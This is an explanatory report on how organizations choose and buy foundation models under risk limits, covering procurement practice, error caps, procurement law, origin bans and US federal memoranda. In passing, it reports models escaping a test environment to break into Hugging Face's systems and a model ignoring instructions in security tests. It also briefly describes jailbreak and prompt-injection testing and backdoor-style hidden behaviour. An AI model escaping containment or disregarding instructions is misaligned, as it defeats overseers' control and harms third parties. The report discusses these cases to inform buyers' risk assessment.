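# How Organizations Choose Among Foundation Models Under Risk Constraints

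## What is bought and who decides

A foundation model is a large AI model that one organization trains on broad data and many others adapt to their own uses. Familiar examples are the models behind chatbots and coding agents. Very few companies or public bodies train their own, so most buy access to someone else's. Before buying, they have to judge whether the model is safe enough for their intended use, usually with limited knowledge of how its maker built and tested it.

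The developer is the organization that trained the model. The vendor sells access to it and may be the developer, a cloud company, a reseller or a software maker. The buyer is the company or public body that pays for the model and uses it. The EU's AI Act divides the roles differently. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025), a guide to the Act from artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a "provider" as anyone who develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" is a body that uses one. A software maker that never trained a model can therefore be a provider. On a plain reading, so can a buyer that commissions a chatbot and launches it under its own name.

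A hypothetical state benefits office in the United States wants a chatbot to answer the public's questions about SNAP, the federal food-benefit program. Callers to real state offices routinely wait more than an hour, according to Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, and staff work from thousands of pages of rules. Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* shows that much of what people want from a benefits chatbot is simple information, such as application status, eligibility criteria, required documents and payment dates. But a mistake about eligibility can cause someone to lose the benefit. Some states already have such chatbots for Medicaid, the public health insurance program, and Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that advocates worry there is little evidence of safeguards.

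### The model and what surrounds it

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) defines a model as its trained parameters (the numbers that training produces, also called weights) and its architecture. It defines a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Under a recital in the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*), a model likewise becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

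For the benefits office, those further parts would include written instructions ("answer only questions about food benefits"), filters that block some questions or answers, a tool that looks up the status of a benefits application, and the state's policy manual as data. The public sees the finished application as a chat window on the office's website, with the office's name on it and, ideally, a way to reach a person.

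A model's good test result is weak evidence that an application will work well if the application relies on an out-of-date manual. A careful system can also keep a middling model from causing problems. Indiana's public chatbot, Ask Indiana, grounds all its answers in existing state content. IT directors, communications staff, lawyers and citizen focus groups tried it before the launch (StateTech, 2026).

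New York City's chatbot for business owners, built on Microsoft's cloud platform, gave answers that would have led them to break the law, for instance by taking a cut of employees' tips. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) puts the reported cost of the chatbot's foundations alone at nearly $600,000. The city took the chatbot down in February 2026, a little over two years after its release. An outsider cannot tell from a wrong answer alone whether the fault lay in the model, the instructions or the documents, and a buyer who purchased the whole system as one product may not be able to either.

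### Four ways a model reaches a buyer

A buyer can deal directly with the developer, go through a cloud company, buy software that includes the model, or download the weights and run them. The route largely determines who can look inside the model and who can alter it.

| Route | Who runs the model | What the buyer can inspect | What the buyer can test | Who can change what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
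| Direct from the developer | The developer | The developer's documents and the buyer's own records of use | The model's answers, through the developer's service | The developer changes the model; the buyer changes its own instructions, filters and data |
| Through a cloud company | Usually the cloud company | The same, plus the cloud company's documents and settings | The model's answers, often with the cloud company's filters in place | The developer issues versions, the cloud company picks which to offer, and the buyer changes the rest |
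| Inside other software | The software maker or its supplier | What the software maker chooses to disclose | The finished product | The software maker, who may swap one model for another; the buyer gets a settings page |
| Downloadable weights | The buyer or its contractor | The weights, though seldom the training data | Anything, as often as it likes | The buyer |

A model can be sold through several of these routes at once. In September 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole US government, announced a deal that lets agencies order OpenAI's ChatGPT models directly, through resellers or on cloud marketplaces. According to federal guidance quoted in Government Executive (2025), what a vendor can disclose depends on its place in the supply chain, and vendors closer to the developer can generally disclose more. The guidance also directs agencies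 not to force vendors to hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights.

If our benefits office wants to keep applicants' details on its own machines, it has an obvious reason to prefer a model with downloadable weights. *Security in a Workflow* (2026) reports a similar concern among cybersecurity practitioners in industry, who were reluctant to send sensitive source code to a hosted model and thought locally run models fit better with internal security rules. But having the weights allows only limited inspection, because nobody can tell from billions of numbers how a model will answer a question about a cash gift. An office that runs its own model must also handle the filters, updates and monitoring that a vendor would otherwise provide.

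### The steps of a purchase

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* and found that AI has to go through the same purchasing process as every other good or service. Private companies have more freedom to shorten or reorder the steps, though large purchases tend to involve most of them.

The office starts by stating its need, which settles much of the eventual risk. A chatbot that tells people which documents to bring carries little risk, but one that tells a particular family whether they qualify comes close to deciding a claim. The caseworkers who answer the phones know the difference, but they are easy to leave out. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires federal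 agencies to have a team from across the agency draw up an initial list of risks at this stage. The team's likely members come from purchasing, IT, cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights, budget and legal offices. The memorandum does not bind a state office, which would have to set up such a team voluntarily.

Staff then research the market, mostly by talking to vendors and watching demonstrations. Vendors choose which questions a demonstration addresses, so difficult ones may never come up. Johnson and colleagues found that sales representatives had considerable influence over what city employees believed AI could do. As a safeguard, Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in AI procurement* (2026) suggests asking to see the product working in a similar agency.

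The office then publishes a request for proposals (RFP), a document describing its needs and inviting written responses from vendors. Procurement officers run this step and keep it fair, while technical and legal staff supply the questions. Omissions matter because vendors in the city study did not report basic information unless someone asked. One team had bought a chatbot service without considering that it might state falsehoods; inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor.

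A committee usually scores the proposals. In one city, ten employees each gave every proposal between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the qualifications of the vendor's team, then met to choose three vendors for a live demonstration. If no criterion covers wrong answers, a proposal loses no points for them. Writing the criteria also requires knowledge of the subject. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a study by Congress's Government Accountability Office, reports that officials on a claims project at the Department of Veterans Affairs said they had struggled to write effective criteria because they lacked technical expertise. OMB wants federal agencies to test proposed products before choosing, as far as practicable.

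A department head, a chief information officer or, in some cities, the elected council approves the award. Cities differ on whether anyone has the authority to reject a purchase because of its risks. One IT director, whose city had made AI reviews compulsory, turned a vendor down for calling basic performance information "proprietary". In other cities the reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead although the vendor had fallen short of the city's standards. Some cities did not require departments to consult IT before buying.

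Lawyers and procurement officers then settle the contract, often using a standard template, which may be the vendor's. Cities generally had to sign before they could use a system behind the vendor's paywall, so they agreed to the contract's obligations before seeing how the system behaved. One city that had trouble reaching its vendor checked the contract and learned that it was entitled to five support calls.

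Once the chatbot is in use, someone has to keep checking its answers. The employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whose job that was. Some welcomed the job as a safeguard against selective reporting by the vendor, while others thought the vendor should do it. Vendors often provided no evaluation after launch. In the benefits office, the caseworkers will probably notice errors first, when callers repeat what the chatbot told them, but that helps only if the office has given caseworkers somewhere to report the errors.

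Renewal is a second purchase, made with better evidence and less bargaining power. The office can now examine months of real questions and answers, but its staff and website depend on the product. The contract may also have an automatic renewal date in the fine print, as Open Contracting Partnership warns.

### Buying without a competition

Many purchases never follow this sequence. Johnson and colleagues concluded that cities acquire most of their AI by other means, though the share can't be reliably estimated from interviews in seven cities. Employees could buy subscriptions on a government purchasing card if the price was below the level at which competition rules begin. Free tools and donations often received no review, and a city could "piggyback" on a contract that another government had negotiated. A free chatbot can mislead as many people as an expensive one, so the assumption behind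 the price thresholds, that expensive purchases are the risky ones, does not hold for chatbots.

Vendors also add AI to products the buyer already has. GAO found that a vendor added a customer-service chatbot to the software GSA bought for tracking building maintenance, although no stated requirement called for one. Cities had trouble switching off AI features in office software they could not do without. In the benefits office, a new "assistant" button might appear in the case-management system without a request for proposals or a scoring committee.

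Agencies have respectable reasons for taking short cuts. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer new. A pilot lets a buyer see a product at work before committing, which the formal process makes difficult, but pilots tend to become permanent. From 2025 GSA offered federal agencies ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for as little as $0.47 to $1 per agency, and by May 2026 about 3.4 million people had access, as FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reported. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, argued there that the real drawbacks of such offers come later, when agencies depend on the tools and have lost bargaining power. Using an existing contract can also limit what a buyer can require. Officials at the federal disaster agency used one to meet a deadline, then found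 that they could not require the vendor to run tests after the award.

### What the vendor knows and the buyer does not

*Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) treats model choice as a case of information asymmetry, in which one side of a deal knows more than the other. The adopting organization cannot determine what data or procedure went into a model's training, so the model has "hidden characteristics" when it is chosen. Model cards (developers' documents on training, test results and known risks) and published test scores narrow the gap, but the seller's side usually writes the cards and picks which scores to show. Companies face this problem as well as governments. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns banks that the results providers supply may be selective or impossible to compare across providers.

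Some of this ignorance exists because vendors withhold information. Vendors in the city study cited intellectual property to avoid answering questions, and some would not say whether they would train their models on city data. Buyers also lack expertise, which disclosure does not fix. A privacy specialist described asking vendors for performance figures and then having no idea whether the figures were good. Vendors do not always know the answers either. A reseller or software maker may know little more about the model than its customer does, and even the developer has probably never tried it on this state's rules about medical deductions. The benefits office knows more than the vendor about the use itself.

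Buyers have long managed to buy ordinary software while knowing less about it than their suppliers. City IT reviews check whether the software is secure, easy to use and compatible with existing systems, and otherwise tend to assume that the programmers got it right. That assumption is reasonable for a program that computes a benefit from a formula, because the same inputs give the same result and a tester can check the formula.

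A foundation model can give different answers to the same question when the wording or settings change slightly. Asked how to report a cash gift from a relative, a model will generally answer correctly that the gift counts as income, but it can also answer that there is nothing to report. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) give this example in *LLMs in social services* and also measure how wrong answers affect trained people. They gave 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles a test on SNAP rules and showed most of them chatbot suggestions, some deliberately wrong. On the questions that unaided caseworkers found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two thirds. Members of the public know the rules less well, so they are even less able to check an answer.

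People also use a model for far more than the buyer intends. They will ask the benefits chatbot about evictions, immigration status and chest pains, and no requirements document will cover everything they ask. The product can change after the sale, with or without notice, when the developer replaces a version or the vendor rewrites the instructions. Even an unchanged model can give wrong answers as facts change. SNAP is going through its largest policy changes since the 1990s, according to Vals AI, so an answer that was correct when the office signed the contract may be false by the time someone relies on it.

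## Risk limits and how they change the choice

A risk limit is a condition on possible harm that a model or vendor must meet to be eligible, whatever its price or quality. The benefits office might require that a chatbot make at most 10 harmful errors in 10,000 answers, where a harmful error is one that could cause someone to lose a benefit. A model that makes 11 is ineligible, even if it is free and better than its rivals in every other way.

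A buyer can set a limit on risk or weigh risk against quality and price. With a limit, the buyer discards every model whose risk is above it, then picks the best of the rest by some other rule. With weights, the buyer keeps every model and picks the one with the highest weighted total of points for quality, low risk and low price. High quality or a low price can then make up for a great deal of risk, so no model is rejected on risk alone.

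A preference is weaker than a limit because it favors some offers without ruling any out. A general promise of safety, such as a vendor's commitment to "responsible AI", has no effect on the choice because no model could be shown to break it. An organization can test a draft requirement by trying to describe an offer it would exclude; if nobody can, the requirement is not a limit.

### Four forms of limit

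The simplest risk limit is a cap on a failure rate, like the 10 in 10,000 above. The organization has to specify whether the cap applies to errors per answer or per person. If the average person asks the chatbot five questions, 10 errors per 10,000 answers means 50 per 10,000 people. It also has to specify which questions count and which version of the system will answer them.

A buyer can instead cap the probability of a large loss by requiring that the chance of losing more than L be no greater than δ (delta), written P(loss > L) ≤ δ. Operations researchers call this a chance constraint. It can distinguish between models that have the same average error rate. For example, two chatbots might each give 100,000 answers a month and average 30 harmful errors. One makes unrelated mistakes, so the probability of more than 60 errors in a month is below one in a million. The other makes no harmful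 errors in 99 months out of 100, but in the hundredth it misreads a new rule and misinforms 3,000 people. Both meet a long-run cap of 10 errors per 10,000 answers, but if the buyer sets L at 60 errors a month and δ at 0.5%, only the first chatbot passes.

A limit can also require a safeguard, such as having the chatbot pass any question about a particular family's eligibility to a person. Staff can check this in a demonstration, which makes it easier to enforce than a rate. But confirming that a safeguard exists doesn't show how much harm it prevents.

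Finally, a buyer can exclude a vendor, a developer or everything from a given country. To do this, the buyer has to know where a model came from but doesn't have to measure anything about it.

### Three models, three winners

The benefits office has offers of three imaginary models. Expected harmful errors are the error rate multiplied by a million answers.

| Model | Quality (of 100) | Harmful errors per 10,000 answers | Price per 1,000 answers | Expected harmful errors in a million answers | Weighted score |
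|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 30 | $4 | 3,000 | 0.67 |
| B | 88 | 8 | $5 | 800 | 0.56 |
| C | 80 | 3 | $2 | 300 | 0.40 |

The office calculates the weighted score by scaling each measure so that the best of the three models gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then weighting quality at 60%, risk at 20% and price at 20%. Model B scores (88 − 80)/(92 − 80) = 0.67 on quality, (30 − 8)/(30 − 3) = 0.81 on risk and 0 on price, so its total is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.56. Model A has the highest total, even though it makes ten times as many harmful errors as C.

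Now suppose the office caps harmful errors at 10 per 10,000, which rules out A. Of the remaining models, the office would choose B for the best quality or C for the lowest price. The facts about the models are the same in all three cases.

If the office picks on quality, its choice depends on the level of the cap. With a cap of 30 or more it picks A, and with a cap from 8 up to 30 it picks B. A cap from 3 up to 8 leaves only C, and below 3 no model is eligible.

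The weights also imply trade-offs that the scoring committee may never have discussed. With this scaling, one point of quality offsets 6.75 harmful errors per 10,000 answers. A saving of $1 per 1,000 answers offsets 9 errors per 10,000, so over a million answers the office would accept 900 more harmful errors to save $1,000. That values avoiding a harmful error at about $1.11, a figure few benefits officials would openly endorse.

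A buyer who dislikes that result could raise the risk weight. If quality and price keep their three-to-one ratio, A wins until risk reaches about 29% of the total weight, B wins from there to about 57%, and C wins above that. But the buyer would need to see the offers before it could tell which weight gives the protection it wants.

Scaling against the offers received also lets a losing offer change the winner. Suppose B wins with a risk weight of 40%, and then a fourth vendor offers model D, with quality of 85, 300 harmful errors per 10,000 and a price of $3. D can't win, but it widens the risk scale so much that A, B and C all score nearly perfectly on it. A now beats B by 0.86 to 0.69. The office can avoid this by fixing the scale before it opens the offers. A cap doesn't have this problem, because D fails it.

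### How procurement law treats the three rules

Public buyers can't always choose freely among these rules. US federal agencies follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which doesn't bind state offices, though state purchasing codes have broadly similar methods. The codified FAR's *Subpart 15.1* (2025) describes a "tradeoff process" for cases where the best choice may be neither the cheapest nor the highest rated. The agency must announce all the award factors and their relative importance, and it can pay more for a better proposal if it records why the benefits merit the cost. This is close to weighted scoring, although an official's written judgment can replace a formula.

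C won under a rule known as "lowest price technically acceptable". The agency judges proposals pass or fail on the non-price requirements, without ranking them on quality, and chooses the cheapest one that passes. The Federal Acquisition Regulation prohibits tradeoffs under this method and restricts its use. Civilian agencies may use it only if, among other conditions, they would gain little or nothing from a proposal that exceeds the minimum, and the lowest price reflects the total cost, including operation and support. They must also avoid it as far as practicable in purchases mainly for information technology services. A benefits chatbot fits these conditions badly, because reducing errors below the cap still helps people. A federal agency would therefore have a hard time justifying the choice of C under this rule.

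The recent rewrite of the FAR made B's route easier to label. In *The Revolutionary Overhaul of FAR Part 15*, Edwards lists four approaches in the new text: the two older ones, a phased acquisition, and an award to the highest technically rated proposal with a fair and reasonable price. The last would suit B if the agency made the cap a mandatory requirement and could defend a price of $5. The Defense Department adopted the new text on March 16, 2026, under its *Class Deviation* (2026). *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, covers Part 15 among other parts.

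One provision of the new text, as Edwards quotes it, applies when the agency has promised credit for exceeding a mandatory minimum. A contracting officer may then negotiate for still better performance, but may also suggest to a vendor that it would be more competitive if it removed the excess and cut the price. With a cap of 10, the margin left by C's three errors could count as such an excess, unless its vendor can show that the low rate is integral to the design, which the provision exempts. An officer could therefore bargain away the safety margin even if the agency had promised credit for error rates below the cap. Since the suggestion is optional, the agency can tell its officers not to make it about safety, or it can set the cap at the rate it wants.

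Under Directive 2014/24/EU, the main EU law on public purchasing, selection criteria cover the bidder's right to trade, finances and technical ability. Award criteria cover the offer, and the authority normally has to publish their weights. A cap on a model's harmful errors describes the product, so it belongs in the technical specifications, and the authority can't award the contract to an offer that fails those specifications. If an authority wants a cap but lists "safety" only among the award criteria, an offer that exceeds the intended cap could still win by scoring well on other criteria.

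### When a limit misfires

Suppose the office had set its cap at 1 error in 10,000, which none of the three models meets. It could cancel the purchase, but callers would go on waiting an hour for a person, who also makes mistakes. It could limit the chatbot to questions about documents and payment dates. Or it could add human review and apply the cap to the whole system. If reviewers caught 90% of harmful errors, B's rate would fall from 8 to 0.8 per 10,000 and C's from 3 to 0.3, and both would meet the cap. The office would need evidence for that 90%, because wrong chatbot suggestions often misled the Los Angeles caseworkers in the study by Gosciak and colleagues. Loosening the cap is also legitimate if the office does it openly. According to Edwards, a federal agency that changes its request has to change it for all competitors and let them revise their proposals.

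Sometimes no model meets a limit because the limit is badly worded. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. A requirement that "no user can remove the safeguards" would therefore exclude every downloadable model, American ones included. The benefits office is worried about members of the public using a chat window, who have no access to the weights, so its requirement should limit what those users can make the finished chatbot do.

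Another limit may be one that only large vendors can document meeting. Showing that a model makes only a few errors in 10,000 answers requires grading thousands of answers, which costs money, as do certificates. If C comes from a small firm that can't pay for either, while A's developer has many certificates, requiring this paperwork could eliminate C, the safest of the three. The law firm Freshfields, in *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), expects the Pentagon's coming AI security requirements to reach deep into the supply chain regardless of a company's size. It also observes that companies that prepared early for previous cybersecurity rules gained a competitive edge.

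Procurement law offers some protection against this. In the EU, an authority can't normally require bidders to have a yearly turnover of more than twice the contract's estimated value. In a US lowest-price competition, an agency that finds a small firm's past performance unacceptable must refer the matter to the Small Business Administration, which decides for itself whether the firm is competent. Neither rule covers the cost of a test, but the office could run the same test on every shortlisted model itself, so that showing compliance no longer depends on a vendor's budget.

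A model can also be safe in one use and unsafe in another. Suppose 5% of the chatbot's questions concern eligibility, and all of C's errors fall there. C's three errors per 10,000 answers are then three in 500 eligibility answers, or 60 per 10,000. If B's errors are spread evenly, its rate on eligibility is still 8 per 10,000. Both models meet a cap of 10 errors per 10,000 across all answers, but only B meets that cap on eligibility answers.

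CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, show that a model can resist one kind of misuse and allow another. Publicly available attacks never "hijacked" it, meaning that instructions hidden in an email or document never led it to carry out a malicious task. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits. It answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the tested US models did. A benefits office whose chatbot reads uploaded letters should care about hijacking and has little reason to care about exploits. The priorities would be different for a general coding agent, so a single verdict on the model would be wrong for some organizations.

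### Limits by country of origin

The best-known exclusions concern the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Taiwan and Australia barred it from government use within weeks of its R1 model drawing worldwide attention in January 2025. In the United States, AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* gives the text of a ban for the Defense Department and its contractors. The ban covers AI developed by DeepSeek, its parent company High Flyer, or any entity in which High Flyer holds at least 20%. Contractors may not use such AI to perform a defense contract. The Secretary of Defense can waive the ban case by case, for purposes such as research, security testing and mission-critical work, but must then take steps to reduce the risk.

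For other AI companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, the text only requires the Secretary to consider guidance against those that pose a risk to national security, and contractors are bound only if the guidance is issued. Freshfields describes the ban as covering all such companies, which is broader than the text. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill described by MeriTalk, would go further by barring all federal agencies from using AI made by companies tied to foreign adversaries unless Congress and OMB approved. Vendors can also be excluded for reasons other than origin, as when the Pentagon excluded the American developer Anthropic after a dispute over contract terms.

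The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) proposed a much broader limit in a November 20 report. It would bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Their main precedent is telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace the equipment.

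Such a limit would be hard to enforce on open-weight models because there may be no Chinese vendor to exclude. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash, two of the three companies the committees examined, had neither paid a Chinese developer nor had a commercial agreement with one. They could download the weights and run them elsewhere; Airbnb runs its customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US-based infrastructure. The third company, Anysphere, built its flagship coding model on one from China's Moonshot AI, which the public learned only after an independent developer identified it. An exclusion clause therefore has to name the underlying model, and the vendor has to disclose it. For this reason, the report asks for a standard on where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of a product's AI components.

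Whether a model's country of origin is just a stand-in for measured risk depends on the risk. In 2025, origin would have predicted results well on tests of "jailbreaks", wordings designed to get past a model's refusals. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that in CAISI's jailbreak tests, DeepSeek's models complied with harmful requests in 95 to 100% of tests, and US models in 5 to 12%. But a buyer who had generalized from DeepSeek to all Chinese models would have been wrong about GLM-5.2, which CAISI found moderately robust to public jailbreaks. Its successor, GLM-5.3, looks worse in another respect. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security firm Irregular.

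American origin also guarantees little about how a model behaves. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts a large library of AI models. Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help investigate and contain the breach, according to *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). When buyers can test for a harm, such as wrong answers or susceptibility to hijacking, origin is a poor substitute for testing, because a ban based on origin will reject some models that would pass and admit some that would fail.

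Some risks don't show up in test scores. In an April 2026 letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China pointed out that Chinese law compels companies to give public security authorities "technical support and assistance" on request. A developer could train a model to behave badly only under rare conditions that no tester tries. It can also change its terms. According to the November report, some big companies need their own agreement before they can use newer models commercially, and Beijing has reportedly weighed limits on foreign use of China's most advanced models.

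These risks depend partly on how the buyer gets the model. If the benefits office sent applicants' questions to a server in China, legal compulsion would directly threaten their privacy. If the office ran downloaded weights on its own machines, the developer would not receive the questions and could not alter the copy. The model could still have hidden behavior, and the office would still rely on the developer for later versions. Origin is therefore a separate risk, and it is larger for a hosted service than for a local copy. An exclusion that treats both the same is simple to apply, but it rules out useful models to avoid a risk that local hosting already reduces.

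A company may also avoid Chinese models because it expects a ban, whatever it thinks of their safety. DoorDash told the committees that it could move most uses to other models almost immediately, but that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. In November 2026, the Trump administration was considering a milder measure that would require US companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, which drew on Reuters. Disclosure is not a risk limit because it doesn't exclude any models, but it would give buyers the information they need to apply a limit by origin.

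### The case for and against strict limits

The best argument for a strict limit is that the organization choosing the model may not bear the harm. In the benefits office, a cheaper contract helps the budget, but a wrong answer hurts a family that had no part in the purchase. Weighted scoring lets the office trade savings against that harm at whatever rate the formula sets. With a limit, the office can't accept more than a set level of risk, however much it would save. The office also commits to the limit before a sales demonstration or discount can change anyone's mind, and vendors know in advance what they have to achieve.

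Economists will object that a limit also implies a price for avoiding an error, and an odd one. Under a cap of 10 errors per 10,000, a model with 10.1 fails and one with 9.9 passes, though no realistic test could tell them apart. The office acts as if avoiding an error were worth any sum just above the cap and, under a lowest-price rule, nothing just below it. Vendors may also stop reducing errors once they meet the cap.

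Each added limit can rule out more offers. If an office sets ten limits, and each offer has an independent 80% chance of passing each one, only about one offer in nine will pass them all. With few bidders left, prices tend to rise, and the only eligible vendor may be good at meeting conditions but mediocre at answering questions about food benefits. Offices also tend to set limits on harms that are easy to count. A cap on wrong eligibility answers is simple to write, but it is hard to put a number on answers so discouraging that people never apply.

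Most of these objections apply to using limits alone or using too many. The office can cap the few harms it would not accept under any terms, then score the remaining offers with weights, including a weight for risk below the cap. In the example, the cap excludes A, so the office compares B with C. When the office rescales the scores between these two, B gets 0.60 for its quality and C gets 0.40 for its lower risk and price. B wins, but C would win if the office cut the quality weight below 50%. The office would then be choosing between 800 expected harmful errors per million answers with B and 300 with C, since the cap has already ruled out A's 3,000.

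## What official rules tell buyers to ask for

A cap of 10 harmful errors per 10,000 answers helps the benefits office only if someone measures each model's error rate before the office chooses. Official rules specify some of what a buyer must obtain before choosing. The most detailed American rules bind federal agencies but not state offices, though a state can copy them, so it helps to imagine a federal agency buying the same chatbot.

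Most of the federal rules are in three OMB memoranda. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it; both date from April 2025. M-26-04, from December 2025, adds conditions for large language models (LLMs), the foundation models that produce text.

### Which uses count as high-impact

The heaviest duties in M-25-21 apply only to "high-impact" AI. The memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), defines this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect such things as a person's civil rights, health or access to government programs. AI can be high-impact even if a person checks its output. An appendix lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including judging applications for benefits, screening job applicants and diagnosing patients. An official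 who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

A system that decides benefit claims is clearly high-impact, but a chatbot that answers questions about benefits is harder to classify. It might wrongly tell a family that they earn too much to qualify, so they never apply. The agency has made no decision about them, and the list of uses presumed to be high-impact covers only AI behind "an agency decision or action". The general definition doesn't specify whose decision counts, so it could include the family's decision not to apply. An agency could defend either reading, and its choice determines whether most of the safeguards in M-25-21 are mandatory.

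The two April memoranda also word the definition differently. M-25-21 uses "a principal basis", which M-25-22 changes to "the primary basis". The second wording is narrower because a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis. The Interior Department's purchasing policy uses the narrower wording, and the Energy Department's uses the broader. The broader wording should prevail because M-25-22 refers to M-25-21 for the term's meaning.

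In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting applicant evaluation or quality checks before a job offer probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Pre-employment screening is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, but the presumption applies only when the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. An agency that describes its hiring tool as support for a human evaluator can therefore argue that the extra duties don't apply.

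For a high-impact use, the agency must test the AI before deploying it and write an impact assessment. The assessment compares the expected benefit with the agency's existing process, using metrics or a qualitative argument. It also covers data quality, effects on privacy and civil rights, and costs. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. Because the reviewer works for the buyer, this review is not an independent test. Later duties include monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

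Vought also deals with the common case in which an agency can't see a model's code, weights or data. The agency can send questions to the service and study the answers, or it can give the vendor test data and get back the results. The second method is weaker because the vendor sees the questions and runs the test. M-25-21 partly addresses this problem by separately urging agencies to make sure vendors aren't training their systems on the test data. A model trained on the test questions can score well on them and still do badly on questions from the public.

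Agencies can avoid these duties in two ways. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement by finding in writing that it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it each year and publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are "of limited scale and duration" and the chief AI officer certifies them. M-25-21 doesn't give a number for either limit. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document the required practices for other high-impact uses, and they must stop any use that doesn't comply.

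### What agencies must test before they buy

M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to older contracts renewed on or after that date. It requires agencies to test proposed products as far as practicable when they evaluate proposals, and to consider building a test environment on their own networks. Earlier, during market research, agencies should ask for demonstrations in conditions close to real use. For the benefits chatbot, that would mean letting caseworkers type in questions from last week's calls, including the misspellings, instead of watching a salesperson type in prepared questions.

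If an agency's planned use is high-impact, or reasonably likely to become so, the solicitation should also disclose this where practicable and tell vendors which documents they must provide. Vendors can then find out before bidding whether they can supply what the impact assessment requires.

OMB's most specific rules on testing apply after the contract is awarded. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. For its independent evaluations, the agency must use data that it has defined itself. This data should be inaccessible to the vendor and resemble the real questions as closely as possible. The agency may let the vendor do the testing "when most appropriate", but it must then watch closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

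An agency may apply the same standard before it chooses a product. Benefits staff could collect 2,000 real questions, remove the names, have caseworkers write the correct answers and keep the set secret from bidders. The memorandum doesn't require that much work before selection. An agency that watches each product answer 20 questions can argue that it has tested as far as practicable. But a model that makes 30 harmful errors per 10,000 answers would most likely make none in 20.

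M-25-22 does not apply to common commercial products that contain AI but have substantial other uses, such as a word processor that suggests spellings. It would probably apply to word processing software that people buy mainly for its AI. Much of the AI that vendors add to products an agency already owns will fall between those two examples.

### The two principles in M-26-04

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025) carries out the July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" and sets out the order's two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that an LLM answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that the LLM is a nonpartisan tool, and its developer may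 not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Agencies must obtain enough information from the vendor to determine whether the LLM complies. The memorandum sets the minimum information required for every purchase and lists further items that an agency may request if the planned use calls for them.

| Item | What it covers | Status |
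|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Which uses the developer considers appropriate and inappropriate | Required |
| Model, system or data cards | Often a summary of training, known risks and safeguards, and test scores | Required, but seldom all three kinds |
| User resources | Tutorials, developer guides and similar help | Required |
| Feedback channel | A way to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be a general inbox | Required |
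| Training activities | Steps that affect factual accuracy, built-in instructions, content filters, and any training done abroad | On request |
| Model evaluations | Results and methods of bias tests, and scores on clear and ambiguous questions | On request |
| Controls for the customer | Extra instructions, tools for comparing models, and features that make a model cite sources | On request |
| Changes by a third party | Filters, instructions or further training added by a vendor that didn't develop the model | On request |

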